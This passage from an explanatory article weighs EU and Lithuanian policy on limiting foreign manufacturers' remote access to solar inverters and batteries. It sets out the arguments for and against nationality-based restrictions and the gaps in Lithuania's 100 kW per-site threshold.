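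The EU has moved more slowly. Since 30 December 2025, member states have had to apply criteria other than price, including cyber security, to at least 30%, or 6 GW, of the renewable capacity they auction each year. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU restrict high-risk suppliers in critical sectors. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on the proposal before it becomes law.

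The best argument for such restrictions is how much power a few companies can reach. DNV estimated that more than a dozen manufacturers can each reach well over 3 GW. China's intelligence law obliges Chinese companies to assist the state, so a manufacturer might have to misuse its access against its will. Waiting for proof is also risky, because the first clear evidence could be a blackout.

Opponents of a rule based on nationality can point out that nobody has confirmed either a malicious hidden radio or a shutdown of part of a European grid through Chinese inverters. Such a rule would miss the flaws in American and German products and do nothing about an intruder in a European manufacturer's server. Cutting off a supplier can reduce security if owners then stop installing updates. Replacing equipment that already works would cost far more than changing its connection.

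Lithuania restricts access instead of banning the equipment, which answers much of this criticism, and the same approach would be sensible for suppliers from any country. The site keeps working without the manufacturer, and updates are installed only after the owner approves them. But the 100 kW threshold equals 20 home batteries and applies to each site separately. The example operator would therefore have to close the manufacturer's connection to its grid battery, where it already has a firewall, but could leave the manufacturer's connection to its 40,000 homes open.
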